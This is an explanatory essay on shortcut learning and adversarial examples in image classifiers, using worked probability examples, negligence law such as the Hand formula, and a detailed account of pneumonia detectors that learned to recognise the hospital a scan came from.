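# Shortcut Learning and Adversarial Examples as Tests of Reasonable Machine Error

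## What shortcuts and adversarial examples are

A machine-learning model that does well in its developers' tests can still fail afterwards because of shortcut learning or adversarial examples. In shortcut learning, the model relies on a cue that went with the right answer in the collected data, and makes mistakes where the two no longer go together. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed, usually very slightly, so that the model gets it wrong. Most of the well-known cases involve image classifiers, which are programs that assign a picture one label, such as "cow" or "pneumonia", from a fixed list.

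### Training and testing a classifier

To train an image classifier, a developer starts with examples that people have already labelled, such as photographs with the name of the animal or chest X-rays with the diagnosis. The classifier is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, often many millions of them. It takes the pixel values of an image and returns a score for each label. A loss function compares those scores with the correct label and returns a single number, which is larger when the answer is worse. For one batch of examples after another, training computes the loss and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. Nothing in this procedure specifies which part of the image the classifier should use. Training keeps a change that lowers the loss whether it makes the classifier more responsive to a cow or to the field behind it.

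A low loss on the training examples proves little, since a large enough model can memorise them. Developers therefore split their data, usually at random, into three parts. They fit the parameters on the training set, use the validation set to choose settings such as model size or training length, and keep the test set for a final check on examples used in neither step. In their textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), Hardt and Recht call success on such unseen examples generalisation, provided the examples come from the same process that generated the training data.

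*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives three conditions for relying on a test score. The test examples must be independent of the model, they must be independent draws from one fixed distribution (the pattern of probabilities with which images and labels occur together), and there must be enough of them. The score is then a valid estimate of the model's error on further data from that distribution. To conclude anything about another hospital, camera or country, a developer also needs an assumption about how the new data relate to the old, and evidence for it. A random split doesn't supply that evidence, because any peculiarity of the collection ends up in all three parts of the split, and a rule that exploits it works as well on the test data as on the training data.

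Medical researchers distinguish an internal test, which uses unseen data from the same sources as the training data, from an external test, which uses data from new sources. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* points out that in an internal test, the training and test data share basic characteristics such as the hospital, the time period and the ethnicity of the patients.

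Models usually perform moderately worse on external tests than on internal ones, and occasionally far worse. *Radiology artificial intelligence*, a systematic review of imaging studies, found 77 that allowed a direct comparison. Performance fell by 6% on average, with results ranging from a 4% gain to a 44% loss. An internal score is therefore useful, but it doesn't show whether a particular model will lose 2% or 40%, and few developers test for this. Pinto Neto and Pinho (2026), in *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers*, reviewed 264 studies of models that diagnose the disease. Among the 252 that reported accuracy, the median for the best model was 95.3%, yet only 20 of the 264 had tested a model on a different cohort, site or dataset. Performance fell in eight of the ten cases where internal and external results could be compared. Pinto Neto and Pinho deliberately favoured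 highly cited papers, so these figures may not hold for the whole field.

### Two measures: AUC and the Bayes-optimal classifier

Accuracy, the share of right answers, can flatter a medical model. If one patient in a hundred is ill, a program that calls everyone healthy is 99% accurate. Researchers therefore often report the AUC, short for "area under the curve", which is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Write S₊ for the score of a random ill patient and S₋ for that of a random healthy one. Then

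AUC = P(S₊ > S₋) + ½ P(S₊ = S₋)

An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* (Hanley and McNeil, 1982) gives the example of a human reader who rated 109 brain scans on a five-point scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". Pairing each of the 58 normal scans with each of the 51 abnormal ones gave 2,958 pairs. A pair scored one point if the abnormal scan had the higher rating, half a point for a tie and nothing otherwise. The total was 2,642 points, which divided by 2,958 gives an AUC of 0.893.

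Hardt and Recht advise readers to treat the AUC sceptically because it compresses a range of trade-offs into one number. They draw two models with the same AUC. With false alarms kept below 10%, one detects up to 80% of positive cases and the other only 50%. For shortcuts, a more important weakness is that the AUC depends on where the pairs come from. Suppose a developer gathers scans from equal numbers of ill and healthy patients, with 90% of the ill from clinic A and 90% of the healthy from clinic B. A program that recognises only the clinic, and gives every scan from A the same higher score, ranks 81% of pairs correctly and ties on another 18%, so its AUC is 0.90. At a third clinic, where it gives every scan the same score, its AUC is 0.5.

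The second measure is an ideal to compare a model against. The Bayes-optimal classifier is the rule that makes the fewest errors possible under a given distribution of data. For each input x it picks the label that is most probable given that input:

h(x) = the label y that maximises P(Y = y | X = x)

Hardt and Recht call this the minimum error rule and illustrate it with abalone, sea snails whose shells have varying numbers of rings. The task is to guess an abalone's sex from its ring count alone. In their data, males are in the majority up to eight rings and females from nine upwards, so the best rule is to guess whichever sex is in the majority at that count. This rule still makes many errors because the ring counts of the two sexes overlap heavily, but no other rule based on rings makes fewer.

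A rule is therefore optimal only for a given set of inputs and a given distribution. In the example of the two clinics, a program given only the clinic would be Bayes-optimal if it labeled every scan from A as ill, and it would be right nine times in ten. A program given the whole scan would generally do better on that data by combining the clinic with the signs of disease than by using the signs alone, unless the signs were enough to settle the diagnosis. So the best possible rule for the collected data can include a cue that is useless or even misleading at another clinic.

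### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a decision rule that performs well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions, such as real-world use. This standard definition comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020). For example, if most cows in the training photographs stand on grass, a classifier can score well by detecting grass, but it then fails on a cow on a beach.

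Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts by elimination. Only some of the rules a model could implement fit the training data, and some of those merely memorise it and fail on fresh examples from the same source. Among the rules that also work on fresh examples, shortcuts fail when the data change in some systematic way, while the intended rule keeps working. The definition relies on a human standard because "intended" refers to what the developers wanted, and Geirhos and colleagues concede that which solution counts as intended depends on who is judging.

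A toy experiment by Geirhos's group shows that training data may do little to determine which solution a network learns. The group trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but was reduced to guessing when the shapes moved elsewhere, because it had learned their positions. It could also have used shape, or counted white pixels, since the moons were smaller. In *Shortcuts*, a plain-language version of the argument in The Gradient, the group adds that location and shape are both valid solutions under that training set-up, so there was no reason to expect the network to prefer shape. A model's design can also affect which solution it learns. A convolutional network, which applies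 the same small filters across the whole image, could not have taken this shortcut.

Showing that a cue is present in the data and showing that a model uses it therefore require separate evidence. A spurious correlation is a link between a cue and a label that holds in the collected data but not where the model is meant to work. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) reserves the word "shortcut" for cases where a model bases its decisions on such a link. It also distinguishes two origins. Some links exist in the world. Waterbirds, for example, spend more time on water than landbirds. Others come from the way someone gathered the data, such as when only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature. Often a third factor, tied to both the image and the label, produces the link, and statisticians call this confounding. In the example above,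 the clinic is such a factor because it is linked to both the scan's appearance and the diagnosis.

*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) uses a narrower definition. It calls a feature spurious only if, during training, the feature carries information about the answer that the proper features lack, and in use it carries none. The stars and moons example would not qualify, because shape already determines the label in training and position adds nothing. The broader definition from Geirhos and colleagues fits documented failures better because it depends on how the model behaves when conditions change.

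In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) planted a cue in training images to measure how its presence in the data leads a model to use it. The cue was JPEG compression, the usual way of shrinking image files, which leaves faint traces in the pixels that people seldom notice. The researchers assigned one of 22 compression settings to each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs. They then varied the probability that a training image received its own class's setting instead of a random one. As that probability rose, accuracy climbed on test images with the same planted link and fell on the original test images, though the fall was too small to notice when the link was weak.

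They also measured separately what a network's internal features contain and what affects its answers. For the first, they checked whether a simple classifier could recover the compression setting from those features. For the second, they checked whether recognition got worse when images of the wrong class shared the test image's setting. Both effects grew as the planted link got stronger. The distinction still matters because showing that a network's features reveal the hospital or the camera does not show that its diagnoses depend on it.

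### Adversarial examples

Take a classifier f, an image x that it labels correctly, and a change d, which consists of one number for each pixel value in the image. The altered image x + d is an adversarial example if

f(x + d) ≠ f(x), where |dᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

Here ε (epsilon) is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make to any one value. This per-value cap is very common, though researchers sometimes cap the total change across the image instead.

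Computers usually store a colour pixel as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. Researchers rescale these to run from 0 to 1, so a budget of 8/255 lets an attacker move each value up or down by as many as eight steps, about 3% of the full range. A red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128, which is hard to see. But the attacker may change every value at once, and even an image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them.

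The formula includes the predicted class but not what the picture shows. Researchers count the new answer as an error because they assume that a picture of a cow still shows a cow after such a small change. This assumption is nearly always safe for ordinary photographs at an epsilon of 8/255. It becomes less safe as epsilon grows, and with a large enough epsilon an attacker could paint in a different animal.

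An attacker with access to the model can find d by holding the parameters fixed and adjusting the pixels to increase the loss. Geirhos and colleagues regard such an attack as a test on the worst possible shifted data for that model. They also argue that adversarial examples result at least partly from shortcut learning, because the altered pixels disturb faint patterns, called non-robust features, that do help predict the label. On this account, both failures occur because the model followed what training rewarded, which was labeling the collected images correctly. Ordinary training does not penalize mistakes on beaches, at other clinics or at x + d.

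A shortcut can fail without anyone intending it, such as when a farmer photographs a cow by the sea or a hospital buys a new scanner. An adversarial example, by contrast, would hardly ever turn up by chance, so someone has to search for it among more possible changes than anyone could list. An external test can therefore expose a shortcut but miss an adversarial weakness, which a developer has to attack the model to find.

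Two questions apply to every failure of either kind. The first is whether a competent learner with the same data and goal would have been justified in drawing the same conclusion. The second is whether the developers took reasonable care in collecting the data and testing the model, which is roughly what a court asks in a negligence case. The answers can differ. In the example of the two clinics, the model's reliance on the clinic was a sound inference from the data, but the developer's conduct is harder to justify. The developer took nine-tenths of the ill patients from one clinic and could have seen the AUC fall to chance just by testing the model on scans from a third.

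## What makes an error reasonable and what makes development negligent

Whether a model's error was a reasonable inference depends on the test used. One test compares the model with the best possible rule for the collected data, and another compares it with a person who has seen the same examples. A third is whether the data contained enough evidence to rule out the shortcut. These tests often agree, but a shortcut can pass one and fail another.

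### Three tests of the inference

Under the Bayes-optimal test, an error is reasonable if the best rule for the collected data would have made it too. Take the two clinics again, where 90% of the ill patients and 10% of the healthy ones came from clinic A. Suppose a scan from A shows clear lungs, and that at both clinics clear lungs are four times as common among healthy patients as among ill ones. The developer collected equal numbers of ill and healthy patients, so the odds of illness are

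(0.9 / 0.1) × (1 / 4) = 2.25 to 1

which is a probability of about 69%. The Bayes-optimal rule therefore labels this patient ill, although the lungs look healthy. At a third clinic where half the patients are ill, the same lungs would put the chance of illness at only 20%.

A network that calls the patient from clinic A ill passes the Bayes-optimal test because it has followed the data. It can still fail the test by giving the clinic more weight than the data justify. If a scan from clinic B shows a shadow that is twenty times as common among the ill, the odds are (1/9) × 20, or about 2.2 to 1 in favour of illness, so a network that answers "healthy" because of the clinic fails. The test's weakness is that it accepts any cue that improves accuracy on the collected data, including one that the developer introduced by accident.

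American courts often judge conduct by what a reasonable person would have done in similar circumstances, and *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (Rane, 2024) proposes applying that standard to AI systems. To apply it to a classifier, a researcher could show people the same labelled images and see what rule they settle on, or compare their errors with the model's, as researchers have done with adversarial examples.

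The result depends heavily on what else those people know. If they know that the labels mean "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia", they will look at the lungs and disregard the clinic. If they see only the labels 0 and 1, as a network does, they may well notice the clinic first because it is easier to see. Comparing the network with people who see only 0 and 1 is fairer, but a patient has more reason to care how it compares with people who know what the labels mean. The result also depends on what people can see. They seldom notice the JPEG traces that Stojnić and colleagues planted in photographs, so hardly anyone would have used them, although the traces carried real information about the label.

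The evidence test depends on what the training data could have shown. None of the pictures of stars and moons contradicted the use of position, so the network's reliance on it didn't conflict with any evidence in them. The case of the two clinics is less clear-cut. One in ten ill patients came from clinic B, which refutes the rule that the clinic alone determines the diagnosis, but not the weaker rule that the clinic helps predict it, because across the developer's scans it did help. Refuting the weaker rule would take scans from a clinic where the link is absent, and a record of which clinic each scan came from.

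With such a record, the evidence test can contradict the Bayes-optimal test. Suppose a developer pools scans from three clinics, each with equal numbers of ill and healthy patients. At two of the clinics, a bright border surrounds 80% of the ill patients' scans and 20% of the healthy patients' scans. At the third, it surrounds half the scans in each group. Across the pool, the border appears on 70% of ill patients' scans and 30% of healthy patients' scans. The best rule that ignores which clinic a scan came from therefore uses the border whenever the lungs alone leave the diagnosis uncertain. But anyone who compared the clinics would see that the border is unrelated to illness at the third, and would distrust it at a fourth. Relying on the border is thus reasonable by the Bayes-optimal test but unreasonable by the evidence test.

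The results differ for the stars and moons. Classifying by position passes both the Bayes-optimal test and the evidence test, but most people would probably sort the pictures by shape. Calling an error "reasonable" therefore means little without specifying the test. The evidence test is the most useful for working out what went wrong, because it shows whether the learner disregarded evidence or the developer never supplied any.

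### Negligence step by step

Negligence is a judgement about what people did. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, describes it as a fault-based rule under which someone who fails to take proper care, and so injures another person, may have to pay compensation. The injured person must prove that the claim is more likely than not to be true. Details vary between US states, but the elements are much the same: a duty of care, a breach of it, causation and an injury.

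Suppose the developer of the two-clinic model sells it to a third clinic. The model gives a patient with pneumonia a low score, the doctor sends the patient home, and the patient ends up in intensive care. A duty of care is usually easy to establish, because courts now tend to recognise a general duty not to create unreasonable risks for others.

Breach means taking less care than a reasonably prudent person would. The standard is objective, so a developer's inexperience or good intentions do not matter. As Choi explains, a developer cannot plead ignorance of a commonly used technique but need not adopt cutting-edge research that practitioners have not yet established. A developer of medical models could not plead ignorance of external testing, because medical researchers have long known about it, even if many of them skip it. The same developer would not need to adopt a defence against adversarial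 examples that first appeared at last month's conference.

The patient must then show that the injury would not have happened but for the developer's carelessness. This depends on whether a test at another hospital would have exposed the failure, whether the developer would have held the model back as a result, and whether the doctor would have caught the pneumonia unaided. *Negligence & AI* (Och, 2026), a litigator's survey of the early cases, suggests that causation may be the hardest element to prove. Model behaviour can be opaque, updates make it hard to establish which version caused the injury, and several people often make decisions between the model's output and the harm.

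Negligence also requires proximate cause, which rules out liability for consequences that are too remote or unforeseeable. Only the general kind of harm has to be foreseeable. It is enough that the developer could have foreseen that a model trained at two clinics might miss illness at a third, even without guessing that the model would rely on the clinic. A deliberate attack by an outsider, such as one using adversarial examples, doesn't necessarily excuse the developer. Choi notes that courts have sometimes treated hijackers as a reasonably foreseeable danger.

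Finally, negligence requires an actual injury. A driver who runs a red light and hits nobody may get a ticket but is not liable for negligence. Similarly, developers whose model fails only in a research paper owe nobody compensation, however careless they were. One can still ask whether they met the standard of care, and the answer depends only on breach and foreseeability.

### The Hand formula

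The best-known method of deciding whether someone breached a duty of care comes from Learned Hand, a US federal appeals judge, in a case about a sunken barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C* broke loose from a pier in New York harbour and struck a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge. It sank with its cargo of flour. Workers from a tug had failed to secure the barge properly, but its attendant had also been ashore for 21 hours. If he had been aboard, he could have called two tugs whose pumps would have kept it afloat.

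Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.*, had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame. He reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the injury if she did (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits a precaution is at fault if

B < P × L

The harbour was crowded with wartime traffic, so the risk was high, and keeping someone aboard during daylight working hours was a modest burden. The court held that the owner should have done so and could recover only two-thirds of the losses from the sinking. Hand offered the algebra tentatively, to bring the idea "into relief", and put no numbers into it.

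Invented numbers show how it would apply to an external test. A company is about to sell a pneumonia model to hospitals. Collecting and labelling scans from three other hospitals would cost $60,000, which is B. The company puts the chance that the model relies on a harmful shortcut at 10%. If it does, the company expects 20 patients to suffer harm worth $100,000 each before anyone notices, so L is $2 million. Then

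P × L = 0.10 × $2,000,000 = $200,000

The expected loss of $200,000 is more than the test's $60,000 cost, so skipping the test would be negligent. Even if the test had only an 80% chance of exposing the shortcut, it would prevent $160,000 of expected losses, still well above its cost. The company could justify skipping it only if the chance of a harmful shortcut were below 3.75%, since 0.0375 × 0.8 × $2,000,000 is $60,000. For an app that sorts holiday photographs, where the same failure might cost users $5,000 in total, skipping a $60,000 test would not be negligent under the formula.

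P, the probability that the model will fail, is the hardest number to estimate, because the external test is the main way of estimating it. A company that hasn't run one can easily persuade itself that the risk is tiny. Published results offer some check on this, since they show that imaging models usually do worse on external tests. A developer who assumed its model would perform just as well would be ignoring readily available evidence.

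### Why common practice does not settle the matter

A developer might reply that hardly anyone in the field runs external tests, as Pinto Neto and Pinho found for Parkinson's disease. If negligence meant taking less care than usual, almost no one who skips these tests would be negligent.

Hand had rejected that kind of defence fifteen years before the *Anna C* case. In March 1928 the tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York. They passed the last good shelter, the Delaware Breakwater, around midnight in fair weather, and a gale then sank two of the barges off New Jersey. A radio forecast earlier that evening had predicted strong winds, but the tugs' masters missed it because their own radios, the only ones aboard, didn't work. Four other tows had put in at the Breakwater that afternoon after receiving an earlier, milder forecast.

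In *The T.J. Hooper*, Hand (1932) held tugs responsible for lacking radios, even though only one towing line supplied its tugs with them. He wrote that reasonable prudence is usually the same as common prudence, but that an entire trade "may have unduly lagged" in adopting new equipment, and that the courts have the final word on what care requires.

The decision is narrower than its reputation suggests. Hand found no custom about radios, because some tugs had them and others did not. His formal ground was that a tug without a working radio was unseaworthy. He also stressed that an adequate set was cheap, reasonably reliable and the only way to learn of certain dangers. External testing resembles the radios in most of these respects. A minority of developers already do it, and it reveals failures that an internal test cannot. The main difference is that an external test can be harder to arrange,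 since it may depend on another hospital's willingness to share patient records.

More recent cases follow the same approach. Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, surveyed reported decisions and found that complying with a standard almost never settles a case in the defendant's favour, and that failing to comply is rarely enough by itself to establish liability. They expect courts to treat AI standards the same way, as evidence of what was feasible and known, especially because these standards are appearing before engineers have much experience of accidents.

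### Whose conduct, and compared with what

Courts let custom set the standard of care for some professions. A doctor who follows an established school of practice meets that standard, even if most other doctors disagree with the school. Choi thinks a customary standard may suit AI developers better than ordinary reasonableness, because their methods are changing quickly and they have not agreed on good practice. Under either standard, Choi wants courts to examine the people who design, test and maintain a system, and objects to rules that focus on the technology because they let its makers distance themselves from the harm.

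That focus suits shortcuts well, because people chose the hospitals and decided which tests to run. But judging conduct requires a benchmark, and Choi concedes that long-standing efforts to define reasonable software development have left experts sharply divided, with little evidence that any one approach is safer. If courts used custom as the benchmark, they could excuse nearly every developer who skips external tests, because such tests are rare in the field. Hand refused to accept that outcome for tugs. Choi replies that courts could still condemn obviously unacceptable practices without expert agreement, and that developers would have to state their customs under oath. The parties could still dispute whether testing at a single hospital is obviously unacceptable.

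Diamantis (2025), in *Reasonable AI*, proposes judging algorithms by their results, which avoids the need for a code of good conduct. An algorithm is negligent if its injury rate is higher than the combined rate for all actors, human and AI, who do the same kind of thing. Diamantis considers a purely human benchmark too lenient, since AI should outperform people at many tasks, and a purely AI benchmark often unworkable because too few comparable algorithms exist.

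Suppose doctors read 900,000 scans a year and make harmful errors on 1% of them, while existing models read 100,000 and make harmful errors on 0.5%. The combined rate is 0.95%, so a new model with a rate of 0.8% passes. If the models later read 900,000 scans and the doctors only 100,000, the combined rate drops to 0.55% and the same model fails. Diamantis counts this as an advantage, because the legal standard for AI rises as AI improves.

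An average can conceal the failures that shortcuts cause. A model with a harmful error rate of 0.4% at nine hospitals and 4% at a tenth, all of the same size, averages 0.76%. It passes against the doctors' benchmark of 0.95%, even though patients at the tenth hospital face about four times the doctors' error rate. A court could calculate the rate for each hospital separately, but there would often be too few cases for a reliable figure. The proposal also disregards effort, because a firm that tested nothing can pass by luck while a careful firm fails if its model turns out slightly worse than average.

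Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, doubts that negligence law can handle AI without help. The article concerns doctors, financial advisers and others who use AI recommendations in their work. These tools are valuable largely because they find patterns that people cannot, so a doctor often can't tell an error from a discovery. If the doctor could not have foreseen the error, extra care would not have prevented it, and the injured patient gets no compensation. Courts normally raise their expectations as they become familiar with a technology. Selbst fears that corporate secrecy and the speed of AI development may prevent them from doing this with AI, and argues that legislation should at least require AI to be interpretable and transparent.

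This argument is much weaker for developers. A radiologist who sees one score cannot tell that it was based on the clinic, but the developer can compare thousands of scores across clinics before selling the system. Choi argues that developers who release an unpredictable system without proper controls are likely to remain responsible, even if they could not foresee the specific harm. Selbst's worry is more persuasive where no known test would have revealed the problem.

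*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) gives a qualified defence of negligence as the liability standard for companies that build foundation models. These are large models trained on broad data and usable for many purposes. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence is flexible enough for such varied uses and accounts better than stricter rules for the benefits that a risky activity brings to other people. Because it is difficult to prove what went wrong inside a company, Ramakrishnan would let some cases reach a jury without further evidence of breach, including cases where a model clearly violates legitimate expectations of safe performance. The drawback is that a model's error would itself become evidence against the developer, even if the developer had tested carefully.

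Ramakrishnan also raises the more serious difficulty that liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. If an external test exposes a shortcut, an injured patient's lawyer can use the recorded results. The Hand formula partly offsets this incentive, because failing to run a cheap test can itself be negligent, but it does little about risks too new to have a standard test. Ramakrishnan therefore calls for regulation that lets government bodies or independent experts check what developers are doing before harm occurs.

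### Current law in the United States and Europe

The United States has no single federal standard of care for AI. According to Och, courts are likely to assemble one from industry practice, voluntary frameworks, expert testimony and the company's own policies. If a firm publicly promises to follow best practice, an injured person's lawyers may later cite that promise as the standard it failed to meet.

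The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for injuries caused by defective products, including software, even if the manufacturer was not at fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The injured person normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. A court must presume a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules intended to prevent that kind of damage, unless the manufacturer rebuts the presumption. The directive also eases the burden of proof if technical complexity makes proving the case excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

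Manufacturers can escape liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states may restrict this defence. The defence would probably fail for a shortcut that an ordinary external test exposes, and have a better chance for a vulnerability to a wholly new kind of attack. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and the 1985 directive continues to govern older ones.

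The EU's AI Act imposes duties that apply even if no one is hurt. Article 10, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires training, validation and test data for "high-risk" systems to be relevant and sufficiently representative, and to take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting of the system's intended use. A developer would struggle to defend a dataset from two clinics if the model were meant for hospitals across Europe. Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the European Commission's summary of it includes adversarial examples among the attacks that developers must take measures to prevent. The Act specifies no perturbation budget or pass mark, so developers and regulators will have to work out how much resistance is enough.

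None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because the technical standards and national arrangements for checking compliance were running late. They will take effect on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as some biometric identification, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices. Until then, a patient presumably cannot use a breach of Article 10 or 15 to make a court presume a defect under the liability directive, though breaches of other safety rules could still have that effect.

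### Four possible verdicts

Whether an inference was sound depends on the data the model received. Whether the developers took reasonable care depends on how they gathered that data, how they tested the model and how much harm it could do. Neither answer determines the other, so there are four possible verdicts. The invented cases below use the evidence test to judge the inference.

| | Reasonable care | Negligence |
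|---|---|---|
| **Sound inference** | After thorough tests at many hospitals, one of them installs a new type of scanner that nobody could have anticipated, and the model misreads its images. | The developer takes most ill patients from one clinic and most healthy patients from another, then sells the model without an external test. |
| **Unsound inference** | Scans from twenty hospitals show that a bright border means nothing, but the model still relies on it under one rare scanner setting. Tests at five new hospitals find no fault because none of them uses that setting. | The model relies on the border despite the same evidence and fails at most new hospitals. The developer never tested it at one. |

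Proving that a model drew a sound inference does little to defend its developer, who may have chosen misleading data. An inexplicable error is poor evidence of carelessness, because a flawed model can pass every test that a reasonable firm would run. Sound and unsound inferences also call for different repairs. The developer has to collect new data if the existing data never contained evidence against a shortcut, but has to change the model or how it learns if the model disregarded that evidence.

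## Pneumonia detectors that recognised the hospital

In the example of the two clinics, a program reached an AUC of 0.90 by recognising only the clinic. Real pneumonia detectors have come close to doing the same. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems to test whether a network trained at one would work at another. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center supplied 112,120 of the scans, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York 42,396 and an Indiana University network 3,807. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the scans were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

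The researchers trained three versions of the same convolutional network, one on NIH scans, one on Mount Sinai scans and one on both. They set aside a fifth of the patients at each of these two hospitals for internal tests and kept all the Indiana scans for an external test. The table gives the AUC for each pairing of training set and test set.

| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | Both pooled | Indiana |
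|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The model trained on scans from both hospitals scored 0.931 in its internal test, which mixed patients from the two, and 0.815 in Indiana. It scored only 0.733 on NIH patients alone and 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone, much the same as the models trained at a single hospital. Adding a second hospital's scans had hardly changed how well the model told ill patients from healthy ones within either hospital.

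Anyone using the model for screening would have noticed the difference. Zech and colleagues set a threshold for each test set so that the model caught at least 95% of the pneumonia cases. At those thresholds, it wrongly flagged 29% of the scans without pneumonia in the pooled test, but 55% at Mount Sinai alone, 77% at NIH alone and 77% in Indiana.

### Ranking patients by hospital alone

A simple rule can show where the extra points came from. It ignores the picture and gives all Mount Sinai patients one score and all NIH patients a lower one. The AUC compares each positive case with each negative one. The rule ranks a pair correctly when the positive case comes from Mount Sinai and the negative one from NIH, and it gets half a point for a tie when both come from the same hospital.

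The pooled test set had 8,388 scans from Mount Sinai and 22,062 from NIH. At the prevalences above, that makes about 2,869 positive and 5,519 negative scans from Mount Sinai, and about 265 positive and 21,797 negative ones from NIH. Mount Sinai therefore supplies a share a = 2,869/3,134 = 0.915 of the positives, and NIH supplies a share b = 21,797/27,316 = 0.798 of the negatives. Then

AUC = ab + ½[a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b] = 0.7305 + ½(0.1850 + 0.0675) ≈ 0.857

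When Zech and colleagues ran such a rule on the actual test set, it scored 0.861. The small difference probably arises because pneumonia was slightly more common in Mount Sinai's test scans than in its whole collection. A program that used no X-rays would therefore have scored higher than either single-hospital model did on patients from its own hospital.

The same division into pairs explains most of the 0.931. When both patients came from the same hospital, the model ranked only 73% of pairs correctly at NIH and about 80% at Mount Sinai. But in about 73% of all pairs, the positive case came from Mount Sinai and the negative one from NIH. To reach 0.931 overall, the model must have ranked at least 97% of these mixed pairs correctly.

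### What the hospital does to the odds

Using the hospital in this way can be good reasoning. If an X-ray shows a faint shadow that is twice as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without, then by Bayes' rule the shadow doubles the prior odds of pneumonia.

Mount Sinai: (0.342 / 0.658) × 2 = 1.04, a probability of about 51%

NIH: (0.012 / 0.988) × 2 = 0.024, a probability of about 2.4%

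A shadow that makes pneumonia slightly more likely than not at Mount Sinai still leaves it very unlikely at NIH. The evidence from an NIH patient's lungs would have to be about 43 times as strong to reach the same probability. Doctors make a similar adjustment when they suspect a disease more readily on a ward where it is common.

The problem arises at a third hospital, in Indiana, where the prevalence of pneumonia is 1.0% and the correct probability for this patient is 2.0%. A model that misclassifies an Indiana scan as one from Mount Sinai, perhaps because the scanners are similar, would estimate 51%.

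### Varying only the prevalence

The pooled scores alone don't prove that the network used the hospital to predict pneumonia, because the two groups of patients differed in other ways. Mount Sinai's patients were 16 years older on average, and their pneumonia may have been easier to see. So Zech and colleagues ran an experiment that varied only the prevalence at each hospital. They drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5% and equal for men and women.

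| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | Internal AUC | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When pneumonia was equally common in the NIH and Mount Sinai data, the model did about as well in Indiana as in its internal test. The further apart the two rates were, the higher the internal score rose, and none of the gain carried over to Indiana. The bottom two rows show that the internal score also rose when most of the cases were moved to NIH, though it should have fallen if Mount Sinai's pneumonia were simply easier to see. When every positive case comes from one source, as later happened with some COVID-19 detectors, the source alone determines the label.

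The experiment is weaker evidence that the shortcut made the model worse in Indiana. The AUC there was 0.732 (95% confidence interval 0.645 to 0.819) with balanced hospitals and 0.641 (0.552 to 0.730) with the most skewed ones, but the intervals overlap considerably.

### How a network can tell where a scan came from

The pneumonia model was given no hospital names, so it had to recognise the hospital from the pixels. Zech's group trained a separate network to do only this, and it correctly identified the hospital for 22,050 of the 22,062 NIH test scans (99.95%) and 8,386 of the 8,388 from Mount Sinai. The group then made heatmaps, which mark the parts of an image that contributed most to a network's answer. These highlighted the small metal tokens that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right. The tokens often looked different from one hospital to another.

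Covering the tokens would not have solved the problem. The researchers divided each of 100 NIH scans into 49 regions, and on average 36 of the regions were each enough on their own to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Differences in scanners, image processing or file compression could leave such traces.

A model built for one hospital could have the same problem. Another of the group's networks distinguished portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department, without error in 6,254 scans. The researchers found out why only after looking through the images. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency scans in inverted colours, so that air appeared white. Pneumonia rates also differed, at 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department, so the type of scanner helped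 predict the label.

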